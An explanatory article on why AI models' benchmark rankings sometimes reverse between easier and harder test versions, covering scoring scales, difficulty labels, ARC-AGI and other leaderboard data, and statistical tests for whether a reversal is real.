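# Capability rankings that reverse between easy and hard versions of a test

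## What scores, difficulty levels and ranking reversals are

Researchers compare AI models by giving them the same test and ranking them by how much of it they get right. Many tests have an easier and a harder version, or contain questions that their makers have sorted by difficulty. Sometimes the model that scores higher on the easier questions scores lower on the harder ones. This is a ranking reversal, and it makes it unclear which model is more capable.

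Suppose that model A passes 95% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones, while model B passes 90% and 40%. (An item is one question or task, which a model either passes or fails.) Neither model is ahead overall until someone decides how many items of each kind the test contains. Let w be the share of easy items. The overall scores, in percent, are then

A: 95w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 65w

B: 90w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 50w

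and A leads only when 30 + 65w is greater than 40 + 50w, which means 15w > 10, or w > 2/3. On a test of 100 items with 70 easy ones, A wins by 75.5 to 75. With 60 easy ones B wins by 70 to 69, though neither model has changed. More generally, if A leads by e points on the easy items and trails by h points on the hard ones, A needs a share of easy items above h/(e + h). Where one model leads on both parts, no mix can put the other ahead.

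MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, illustrates how much the mix of questions can matter, although the divide is between subjects rather than difficulty levels. Of its 14,042 questions, 10,889 are outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 models and found that the total score follows the larger group of questions more closely. Someone who picked the top 50 models by total score would miss about 22% of the 50 best models for technical subjects.

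One response is to give hard questions more weight, as *RankLLM* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes. Its weighting ranks a small model with 20.2% accuracy above another with 30.49%, because the first did better on the hard questions. But choosing a weighting amounts to choosing a mix of easy and hard questions, and a user who needs a model for routine work has little reason to accept this one.

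### Scores, logits and ability

A model's score is the share of items it passes, and a ranking is the order of models by score. Because a test has a finite number of items, a model's observed score can differ from its expected score, which is the average it would get over endlessly many items of the same kind. A true reversal is one that holds for the expected scores, so a reversal in the observed scores may be due to chance.

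Percentages are awkward to compare near 0 and 100 because they can't go past those limits. Statisticians therefore often use the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, or ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. A model that passes nine items for each one it fails has odds of 9 and a logit of ln 9, or about 2.2. The logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts a logit x back to a probability. It is S-shaped and flattens out towards 0 and 1 without reaching either.

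| Logit | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% |
| −2 | 11.9% |
| −1 | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% |

An increase of one logit raises a score of 50% by 23 percentage points, but raises a score of 88.1% by only about 7, to 95.3%. The choice of scale therefore changes which of the two models from the beginning has the larger lead. In percentage points, B's lead on the hard items (10) is twice A's lead on the easy ones (5), but in logits A's lead is larger, about 0.75 against 0.44. On both scales, A leads on the easy items and B leads on the hard ones.

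Logits also connect scores to ability, a number that a statistical model assigns to an AI model to explain its passes and failures. In the simplest item response models, the logit of the probability that an AI model passes an item is the AI model's ability minus the item's difficulty. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which an AI model passes it half the time.

### Where difficulty labels come from

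That definition bases difficulty on the test-takers' answers. External difficulty is instead a label that someone assigns, by one of several methods, without looking at the tested models' answers.

Human completion time is the usual difficulty label for tasks in which an AI agent works through many steps. The evaluation organisation METR used it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) summarises the method as fitting a logistic curve of a model's success against the logarithm of the time people need, then reporting the time at which predicted success is one half. The label depends on who is timed, since people who lack an employee's background knowledge take longer over a task and very skilled people finish sooner. Human time also matches difficulty for AI unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen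 and Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption of a straight-line relation and found, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A test that labelled 5-minute tasks easy and 25-minute tasks hard would therefore be comparing tasks of almost equal difficulty for AI.

On computer desktop tasks, the time a human needs matches difficulty for agents even less closely. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sorts its tasks by estimated human time into easy (under 30 minutes), medium, and hard (over 2 hours). Of the hard tasks, 76.3% are also hard for agents, but so are 44.4% of the easy ones, often because they require quick reactions to what is on the screen.

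Contests and exams provide another kind of difficulty label. Organisers may rank problems by the round or division in which they appear, or by how many contestants solved them. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) bases its difficulty levels on the results of a nationwide cohort of exam candidates. The stage of an exam is a cruder label. *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,198 questions modelled on two professional finance qualifications and compared each question's exam stage with how often 17 AI models got it wrong. The association was only 0.174 on a scale from 0 to 1.

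Difficulty labels look cleanest when they come from a puzzle generator, a program that produces puzzles of any chosen size. The designer sets a number, such as how many disks to move or digits to multiply, and the task otherwise stays the same. A designer can still misjudge which setting makes a task harder. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for data-science agents, ranks the kinds of answer it asks for from easy to hard. The ranking held on average, but on one of the benchmark's two exams, scores moved in the predicted direction in only 5 of 9 task families.

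Human-based difficulty labels mostly agree poorly with how difficult items are for AI models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of items in six datasets from the answers of thousands of models and compared it with school grade, expert ratings, question length and similar measures. Most correlations were close to zero. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 on another.

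### Why the models' own failures are a circular label

Defining hard items as the ones that AI models fail works well for many purposes, but it is circular when the question is how success depends on difficulty, because the difficulty labels already depend on whether models succeeded.

Defining difficulty by the results of one of the models being compared can reverse their ranking even when the models are equally capable and the items equally difficult. Suppose models A and B each pass a random half of 1,000 equally difficult items, and an item counts as hard if A failed it. A then scores 100% on the easy items and 0% on the hard ones, while B scores about 50% on both.

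A larger panel of models weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Lin and colleagues call a question hard if the models' average success on it, balanced between two groups of models, is at most one third. The average score on hard questions therefore cannot exceed one third, so scores fall steeply from easy to hard by definition. To limit this, they set each model's difficulty bands using only the other sixteen models. This is sensible for scoring one model, but in a comparison the two models get slightly different sets of hard questions. It would be cleaner to leave both out when setting the bands.

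A difficulty label based on one model can also be biased against closely related models, because they may share its weaknesses. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made four language tests harder by removing the items that simple classifiers could solve using one model's internal representations. They did this separately with 18 different models. The ranking of the tested models changed with the model used for filtering, and scores fell especially far for models built on the same base as that model. This bias may not explain all of the changes in ranking, because on two of the tests the strongest filters pushed every model's score close to chance, where a few items can move a model several places.

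*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) points out that item response methods have no theory of an item's intrinsic difficulty and instead estimate it from a population of solvers. A single difficulty number per item makes sense only if the members of that population find roughly the same items hard, and a reversal is a reason to doubt that they do. Kordi and colleagues partially checked their difficulty levels by testing models from a family that had not been used to set them. Those models' accuracy still fell steadily from the easiest items to the hardest. This supports the ordering for an average model, but it does not show whether two particular models lose accuracy at the same rate. An external difficulty label is safer for that comparison, though it may be a poor measure.

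### A reversal and a narrowing gap

Which model seems to cope better with difficulty can depend on the scale used to compare them. Suppose model C passes 50.0% of the easy items and 11.9% of the hard ones, while model D passes 26.9% and 4.7%. In percentage points, D loses less than C, and C's lead shrinks from 23 points to 7. In the table of logits, C goes from 0 to −2 and D from −1 to −3, so each loses two logits and the gap stays at one. In ratios, the gap widens, since C passes about 1.9 times as many easy items as D and about 2.5 times as many hard ones.

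Psychologists have argued for decades over this pattern, which they call an interaction because the effect of one factor (here, which model takes the test) depends on the level of another (here, difficulty). In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined an experiment in which people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and in which recall falls faster in one condition than in the other. Whether forgetting is really faster in that condition depends on the curve linking the quality of what is stored in memory to the probability of recall. Loftus drew four possible curves, all monotone, meaning that higher quality always gives a higher probability of recall. Under two of them forgetting is still faster in that condition, under one it is equally fast in both, and under the other it is slower. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped, like the logistic, would not settle the question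 unless one also knew its exact form.

A crossing, where A scores above B on the easy items and below B on the hard ones, remains under any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores. Such a rescaling preserves the order of any two scores, so A's score minus B's stays positive on the easy items and negative on the hard ones, and the two differences cannot be made equal.

If the gap between two models narrows or widens without reversing, rescaling the scores can always make it equal on both levels, provided that both models do worse on the hard items. The leader's easy score is then the highest of the four, and the other model's hard score is the lowest. Replacing the scores, from lowest to highest, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 (or 0, 1, 1 and 2 if the middle two are equal) keeps their order and makes the two gaps equal. This method fails if one of the models does better on the hard items, but then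 the difficulty labels are wrong for that model.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call these two cases removable and non-removable. They went through a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, found 66 significant interactions between two factors with two levels each, and judged only four non-removable. They add a borderline class for lines that touch without crossing, as when two models tie on the easy items and differ on the hard ones. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, warn that such a tie may arise only because the test cannot detect small differences near its ceiling.

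Even if nobody should rescale scores at random, there may be no single right scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues argue that a good model of the underlying process may justify one scale and a more detailed model another. They accept statements about the raw scores themselves, and that seems the right place to draw the line. If a company wants to know how many tasks will fail, C's lead over D really is smaller on the hard ones. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, likewise make the choice of scale depend on the decision at hand. But it doesn't follow from D losing fewer points that D's ability holds up better.

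With more than two models, rescaling the scores may not be able to remove an interaction between model and difficulty, even if no two models swap ranks. Loftus gives an example with three levels of each factor, which can be restated with three models and three difficulty levels as follows.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Q | 65% | 50% | 45% |
| P | 55% | 35% | 10% |

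R leads Q and Q leads P on every level, so the ranking never reverses, but there is no scale on which the gaps between the models are the same at every level. Suppose there were. Each score on that scale would be the sum of a number for the model and a number for the level. R's medium score is above Q's easy score, so R + medium > Q + easy. Q's hard score is above P's medium score, so Q + hard > P + medium. Adding the two and cancelling the shared terms gives R + hard > P + easy. But R scores 50% on the hard items and P scores 55% on the easy ones, so no such scale exists.

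All this applies to expected scores. Loftus notes that sample averages may cross where the true averages do not, or the other way round. Researchers long lacked a statistical procedure for deciding whether an interaction in noisy data is removable. Dunn and Anderson (2024) set out to provide one in *The monotonic linear model*.

An observed reversal has four possible causes. The two models may have swapped places by chance because the test had too few items to settle their order. One level may be so close to a ceiling or a floor, where nearly all models pass or fail nearly every item, that its scores are a poor measure of ability. One model's success rate may fall faster than the other's as the same kind of task gets harder. Or the harder version may require a skill that the easier one hardly needs, and the models may rank differently in that skill.

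## Recorded reversals and how common they are

A reversal is easiest to establish where a benchmark has a harder successor and one organisation has tested the same models on both. ARC-AGI, maintained by the nonprofit ARC Prize, has three versions. In the first two, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Version 2, released in March 2025, uses more abstract rules and combines several in one task. Version 3 consists of small computer games.

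### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's o3 led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 by 60.8% to 35.7% on version 1 of ARC-AGI but trailed it by 6.5% to 8.6% on version 2, according to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. Opus 4 also scored below o3-pro, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on version 1 but above all three on version 2.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists 100 scored tasks for version 1 and 120 for version 2, so o3's lead on version 1 is about 25 tasks and Opus 4's lead on version 2 is two or three. ARC Prize drew no conclusion from the reversal. It described all the systems as failing version 2 and recommended version 1 for comparing them.

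Each model ran with the same settings on both versions. o3 used high reasoning effort, and Opus 4 had a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It is less clear whether the two models had equal resources, because on version 2 Opus 4 cost $1.93 per task and o3 cost $0.83.

ARC Prize also counts a missing answer as a wrong one. When it first tested o3 at high effort, in April 2025, the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks on version 1 and 15 of the 120 on version 2. ARC Prize kept these results off its leaderboard. In June it still reported consistent timeouts at higher reasoning limits. A low score may therefore mean that a model didn't finish, rather than that it got the rule wrong. The four configurations ARC Prize ranked in April, o3 and o4-mini at low and medium effort, came out in the same order on both versions.

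### The three versions in late 2026

ARC Prize's *Results* listed 38 models on 20 November 2026. Version 1 of the test no longer separates the best of them, since ten are tied at 98.5%. One of the ten, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, also ranks first on the harder versions, with 95.8% on version 2 and 100% on version 3, so the ranking does not reverse at the very top.

There are clear reversals further down. Moonshot's Kimi K3 leads xAI's Grok 4.6 on version 1, 94.5% to 87.5%, but trails it on version 2, 60.4% to 67.1%. Each lead is seven or eight tasks, so this reversal is more even than the one between o3 and Opus 4.

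The largest reversals involve version 3, which has 135 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that players get no instructions and must discover the rules by acting. A game can earn partial credit, so the score is not just the share of games won. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By November scores ranged from 0.17% to 100%, wide enough to allow very large reversals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 leads Claude Sonnet 5.5 on version 2, 92.5% to 83.9%, but trails it on version 3, 7.78% to 72.44%.

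The results page gives one row per model, and some rows combine several variants, so a reversal can come from a change in settings. Claude Opus 5's scores on versions 1 and 2 come from its "Max" effort setting, but its version 3 score comes from the lower "High" setting, the only one the short testing window allowed (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In the published row, Opus 5 is ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash on version 2 (90.4% to 89.2%) and behind it on version 3 (30.16% to 35.00%). At "High", Opus 5 scores 88.3% on version 2, which puts it behind Gemini on both versions and removes the reversal.

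GPT-5.6's low score on version 3 also depends on settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI raised it to 38.3% by changing two API settings. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, accepted such changes as long as the settings are general-purpose and available to all users, and testers report both the settings and the cost. At 38.3%, GPT-5.6 ranks above Opus 5, as it did on version 2, but still far below Sonnet 5.5.

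The table shows some reversed and unreversed pairs. The first model in each row leads on the easier version, and scores are percentages. The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested both models with the same prompts. It compares scores on all their questions with scores on just the hard ones.

| Models | Easier version | Harder version | Number of items | Each model's settings the same on both? | Order |
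|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high), Claude Opus 4 | ARC-AGI-1: 60.8, 35.7 | ARC-AGI-2: 6.5, 8.6 | 100; 120 | Yes | Reversed |
| o3-pro (high), Claude Sonnet 4 | ARC-AGI-1: 59.3, 40.0 | ARC-AGI-2: 4.9, 5.9 | 100; 120 | Yes | Reversed |
| o3 (medium), o4-mini (medium) | ARC-AGI-1: 53, 42 | ARC-AGI-2: 2.9, 2.3 | 100; 120 | Yes | Held |
| Kimi K3, Grok 4.6 | ARC-AGI-1: 94.5, 87.5 | ARC-AGI-2: 60.4, 67.1 | 100; 120 | Not stated | Reversed |
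| Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | ARC-AGI-1: 97.5, 94.5 | ARC-AGI-2: 90.4, 60.4 | 100; 120 | Not stated for Kimi K3 | Held |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-2: 92.5, 90.4 | ARC-AGI-3: 7.78, 30.16 | 120; part of 135 games | No | Reversed |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | ARC-AGI-2: 92.5, 83.9 | ARC-AGI-3: 7.78, 72.44 | 120; part of 135 games | Not stated | Reversed |
| GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-2: 95.8, 93.8 | ARC-AGI-3: 100, 97.72 | 120; part of 135 games | Not stated | Held |
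| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, Qwen2-0.5B | All questions: 30.5, 20.2 | Hard questions: 2.4, 5.5 | 35,550; a subset | Yes | Reversed |

### Successors that are harder to compare

BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, became much less useful once leading models scored above 90% on it. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced each task with a harder one of a similar kind. The new test has 4,520 questions, with inputs about six times as long. Of the 12 models tested, o3-mini did best, answering 54.2% of the questions correctly.

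The order of the other models depends on how one averages. DeepSeek R1 ranks second by the share of all questions answered correctly, with 34.9% against 23.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Kazemi and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean of the task scores, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. They add one point to every score to avoid dividing by zero. A few scores near zero pull this mean down sharply. R1 scored 76.5% on counting objects but 0% on both tracking objects' properties and finding meeting times. Its harmonic mean is 6.8%, below both Gemini 2.0 Flash (9.8%) and the smaller Flash-Lite (8.0%). Of the 66 pairs of models, 6 swap places between the two averages, although the questions and answers are the same.

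Comparing these rankings with those on BIG-Bench Hard therefore requires using the same average for both tests, and the strongest models all score close together near the top of the older one. Kazemi and colleagues also revised each task in the new test until two Gemini models scored below 70% on it, and they warn that comparisons between those two and other models may be unfair. Closely related models may be disadvantaged too, as happened when Phang and colleagues filtered language tests with one model. These results are thus poor evidence for or against a change in the rankings.

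Tests of coding agents raise a similar problem. In SWE-bench Pro, a model makes changes to real software projects. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. *DeepSWE*, a benchmark from the startup Datacurve, requires solutions with 5.5 times as much code as SWE-bench Pro. It has only 113 tasks, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that each configuration attempts the full set four times and that all configurations use the same agent software.

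VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that the leading models scored close together on SWE-bench Pro but further apart on DeepSWE. At DeepSWE's launch, GPT-5.5 scored 70%, GPT-5.4 56%, Claude Opus 4.7 54% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32%, each plus or minus four or five points. This widening of the gaps is a weaker result than a reversal because it depends on the scale of measurement.

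Small differences in order between the two boards would mean little, because the margins of error of closely ranked models overlap. *SWE-bench Pro*, a vendor's page, reproduces June 2026 scores from Scale AI, which made the benchmark. The models in ninth to twelfth place score from 41.8% down to 38.7%, each with a margin of about 3.5 points. On DeepSWE, the margins of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 overlap almost completely. The vendor's page also mentions that the ranking changes on 276 tasks from companies' private code. Scores are lower on those tasks, but no model can have seen them before, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

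Agent benchmarks also provide some indirect evidence that rankings stay stable as difficulty changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares shortening a test to its easiest tasks with shortening it to the tasks that between 30% and 70% of agents pass. The two methods rank agents almost equally well. On two of the benchmarks, CoreBench Hard and SciCode, this is expected because all of the easiest tasks also fall in the 30–70% range. Where the easiest tasks had pass rates of 70% to 100%, the tasks in the 30–70% range ranked agents better, by 0.078 on a correlation that equals 1 for identical orders.

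### Reweighted and replaced tests

Zhang and colleagues' method, Empirical Interaction Propagation (EIP), changes how much each question counts without changing the questions. They used it to rank 30 models on 35,550 questions from six benchmarks, then compared the result with a ranking by plain accuracy. Twenty-four models changed place. The average move across all 30 was 1.6 places, and the largest was four. The ten most accurate models moved 1.0 place on average, the middle ten 1.4, and the ten least accurate 2.4.

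A likely reason is that the method divides a question's difficulty weight among the models that solved it, so a correct answer that few others gave can earn as much credit as many common ones. A weak model has few points to begin with, and a handful of rare answers can move it above similarly ranked models. Qwen2-0.5B overtook DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat this way. Strong models collect most of the common points and many of the rare ones, so the weighting changes their ranks less. It can still produce small changes near the top. GPT-4o had the higher accuracy, but Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked above it after scoring 0.6 points higher on the hard questions.

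A rank change after reweighting is weaker evidence of a reversal than separate scores on easy and hard items, because it doesn't show how large the lead is at each level or how many items that lead is based on. The weights also vary by question, so two models can swap places because of questions that are about equally hard. EIP derives its weights from the answers of the models it ranks, which makes its measure of difficulty circular.

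An unchanged rank doesn't rule out a reversal either. In the example at the beginning, model A stays ahead of model B as long as easy items carry more than two thirds of the weight, so cutting their weight from 80% to 70% would not reveal the reversal.

Changing the whole set of tests can move models much further. In 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts open models, replaced the benchmarks behind its Open LLM Leaderboard with harder ones, and some models moved by up to 59 places. The new set also included tests of quite different abilities, such as following instructions about the form of an answer, so this was not a clean comparison of an easy and a hard version. A crowded leaderboard also exaggerates movement, since a change of a point or two can move a model past dozens of others.

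### Model size and question difficulty

An older finding suggests that the rankings of whole groups of models could once reverse in a regular way. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, studied 56 models on six multiple-choice datasets where accuracy had stayed flat as models grew and then risen sharply. They grouped the questions by difficulty, using ten groups for MMLU, and tracked accuracy on each group against training compute.

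Instead of counting passes, Wu and Lo scored the probability that a model gave to the correct choice, after rescaling the probabilities of the available choices so that they sum to 1. The score for a group of questions is

−(1/K) Σ (pₜ − 1)²

where K is the number of answers and pₜ is the probability of the correct choice in answer t. A perfect model scores 0, and one that gives the correct choice no chance scores −1. This measure picks up improvements that are too small to change which choice a model prefers.

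Scores on the easy questions first rose with training computation, then fell, then rose again. Scores on the hard ones first fell and then rose. For a while the two trends roughly cancelled out, which kept the total score flat. So among small models, the one with more training could be better on easy questions and worse on hard ones, while among somewhat larger models the reverse could be true. Once the total score began to rise sharply, more computation improved scores on both.

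The grouping is open to the objection about circular labels, because Wu and Lo used the answers of the models below that point to set each question's difficulty, and the opposing trends appear among those same models. But some of the hard questions do contain a recognisable trap. One asks where heat "doesn't" flow, and the small models gave the correct choice an average probability of 0.18, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four choices.

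Later data from Zhang and colleagues show no such opposition in one family. Across three Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), accuracy rises from 10.2% to 21.0% to 51.2%. Easy questions make up 60% to 63% of each model's correct answers, while hard ones make up about 16% for the two smaller models and 11% for the largest. Multiplying the hard shares by accuracy shows that the models correctly answered hard questions equal to 1.6%, 3.3% and 5.7% of the whole test, so the larger model is ahead on hard questions as well as easy ones. Three models are too few to overturn a result from 56, but they show that rankings need not reverse as models get larger, even among small models.

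### How often the order changes

ARC Prize's June 2025 tables list scores on both versions of the test for ten systems, which makes 45 pairs. One pair ties on version 2. Of the other 44, 37 keep their order and 7 (16%) reverse. Four of the seven reversals involve Claude Opus 4, and without it 3 of 35 untied pairs reverse.

The results page as of November 2026 allows a much larger count. Of the 606 untied pairs between versions 1 and 2, 45 (7%) reverse. All 45 are among the 268 pairs separated by 7 points or less on version 1, so 17% of those closer pairs reverse and none of the other 338 do. In 20 of the reversals, the lead on version 1 was at most one point, which is no more than one task.

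Rankings are less stable between versions 2 and 3, where 22 of 170 untied pairs (13%) reverse. For example, GPT-5.6 leads Grok 4.7 by 31 points on version 2 but trails it by about 2 on version 3. Using OpenAI's figure of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 instead of ARC Prize's removes that reversal and two others. Among the remaining 19, the largest overturned lead is about 20 points.

Comparing EIP with plain accuracy gives a similar rate of reversals, although it involves a change of weights. Zhang and colleagues measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. They report it as 0.876 in one place and 0.849 in another. Thirty models form 435 pairs, so about 27 or 33 pairs (6% to 8%) change order.

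In these comparisons, 84% to 94% of pairs keep their order, compared with the half expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The reversal rate depends heavily on which models are on the list. Adding a few very weak ones lowers it by creating many pairs that will never reverse. For someone choosing between two models a few points apart, the 17% reversal rate among close pairs is more relevant than the 7% overall.

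## Reversals produced by chance

Of the 45 reversals between the first two versions of ARC-AGI in late 2026, 20 overturned a lead of no more than one task. Luck can easily produce such a lead because a test has a limited number of items and a model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next.

Suppose two models are equally good and take two independent tests. Leaving tied scores aside, each model scores higher on each test half the time, so their order reverses between the tests half the time. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, of which about 22 reverse on average. The reversal rates in ARC Prize's tables, 7% and 16%, are much lower than half because most of the listed models differ widely in ability.

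Chance can also reverse the order of models whose true scores differ. If q is the probability that the worse model scores higher on one test, the order changes between two such tests with probability 2q(1 − q). The table gives this probability for two models that score near 50%, with the same true gap on both tests and independent errors.

| True gap | 41 items per test | 100 items per test | 1,000 items per test |
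|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 points | 49% | 48% | 30% |
| 5 points | 44% | 36% | 2.5% |
| 10 points | 30% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 20 points | 6% | under 1% | under 0.1% |

### Standard errors and the size of a test

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the observed and the expected score. For a model with pass rate p on n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

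FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, shows how large this error can be. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research mathematics. Tier 4 has 43 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, but two are public, which leaves 41 for ranking models. At a pass rate of 30%, the standard error on 41 problems is √(0.21/41), or about 7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are their separate standard errors, so here it is about 10 points. Two equally good models would differ by 10 points or more about a third of the time.

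Halving the error takes four times as many items. To detect a true gap of d near a pass rate p, a test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

items. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which statisticians call 80% power. For a 5-point gap near 50%, n is about 1,570 items for each version of the test. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 have 100 and 120.

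Even large differences can be inconclusive on small sets of problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4 the order reversed, with the model solving 25% of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the other 20. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, so chance can't be ruled out for either. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 7% for a Tier 4 result at least this unlikely if access made no difference.

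### What pairing saves

These formulas assume that the two models' errors are independent. Usually both models answer the same items, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and much of the error cancels in the difference. Only the items that exactly one model passes affect the lead. If A alone passes a share b of the items and B alone passes a share c, A's lead is b − c and its standard error is

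√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Two models that each pass 30% of the items would disagree on 42% of them if their answers were unrelated. If they disagree on only 21%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between their scores on 41 items falls from 10 points to 7. The same correlation would reduce the 1,570 items in the previous calculation to about 785.

Pairing requires item-by-item results, but most leaderboards publish only totals. Outsiders then have to use the unpaired error, which is usually too large and makes real reversals harder to confirm.

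### A test for a reversal

To confirm a reversal, the data must support both A's lead on the easy version and B's lead on the hard one. A reasonable test is to take A's score minus B's on each version and divide it by its standard error, which gives a number called z, and to require that the two z values have opposite signs and both be far enough from zero.

In 1985, the biostatisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test of this kind for whether a treatment helps some groups of patients and harms others, which they called a qualitative interaction. The test adds up the squares of the positive z values and the squares of the negative ones separately, then compares the smaller sum with a critical value. At the 5% level, the critical value is 2.71 for two groups and 4.23 for three. With two difficulty levels, a reversal is therefore significant at the 5% level only if one z value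 is above √2.71, or about 1.645, and the other is below −1.645.

The false-alarm rate reaches 5% in the worst case, when one model is far ahead on one version and the two are equal on the other. If they are equal on both, the rate is only 0.5%. If one model truly leads by 5 points on the easy version, the other truly leads by 5 points on the hard version, and scores are near 50%, detecting the reversal with 80% power takes about 1,680 unpaired items per version.

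The reversal between o3 and Claude Opus 4 fails this test. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 leads by 25.1 points (z of about 3.7), but on ARC-AGI-2, Opus 4 leads by only 2.1 points (z of about 0.6). The 27.2-point change in the gap between the two versions is clearly significant (z of about 3.6), but it isn't enough to establish a reversal, because the gap would also change if o3 were better on both versions by different amounts. The size of the change also depends on the scale, while the direction of each lead does not.

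If two equally good models take the same items, each item on which they disagree is like a coin toss. The probability that model A wins four out of four is 1/16, or about 6%, and the probability that it wins five out of five is 1/32, or about 3%. A lead of fewer than five items therefore can't be significant at the 5% level, even if the models disagree on no other items. Neither Opus 4's lead of two or three tasks nor any of the 20 reversals with a lead of at most one task on ARC-AGI-1 can reach that level.

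The evidence is stronger for two other pairs. Kimi K3 led Grok 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1 with an unpaired z of 1.7 and trailed it on ARC-AGI-2 with a z of 1.1. A paired test could make this reversal significant only if the two models' results differed on no more than about 20 of the 120 tasks. GPT-5.6's lead over Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 has a z of 2.1, and Sonnet's 65-point lead on ARC-AGI-3 would be almost four standard errors even if the score came from only ten games. This reversal is significant if someone chose the pair in advance.

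### Repeated runs and related items

Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 problems then in the private Tier 4 set, once through the web app and once with its usual software. The model solved six problems in each run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the combined total as eight, which implies that only four were solved both times. The web app run put GPT-5 Pro one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead that Epoch AI called not statistically significant.

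Averaging over several runs removes part of the error. With k runs on n items, the squared standard error is

(V_items + V_runs/k)/n

where V_items is the variance of the model's pass probability from item to item, and V_runs is the average variance of its result on a single item from run to run. With one run, the two add up to p(1 − p). Suppose that the pass rate is 30% and that 0.14 of the total of 0.21 comes from the items. On 41 items, ten runs would then reduce the error from 7.2 points to 6.0, and no number of runs could bring it below 5.8.

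The part due to the items matters in judging whether a reversal is true, because a true reversal has to hold beyond those 41 problems. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which model does better on them.

Reporting only the best of several runs biases scores upward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives each score as the maximum at any effort setting, and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* uses each model's highest-scoring configuration from Epoch AI's data. If a model had five equally good settings and each score had a run-to-run error of 4 points, the best score would be nearly 5 points too high on average. The score of a model tested at one setting would not have this bias. LLM Reference's best result for GPT-6 Astra, 97.6%, comes from medium effort, so more effort did not produce a higher score there.

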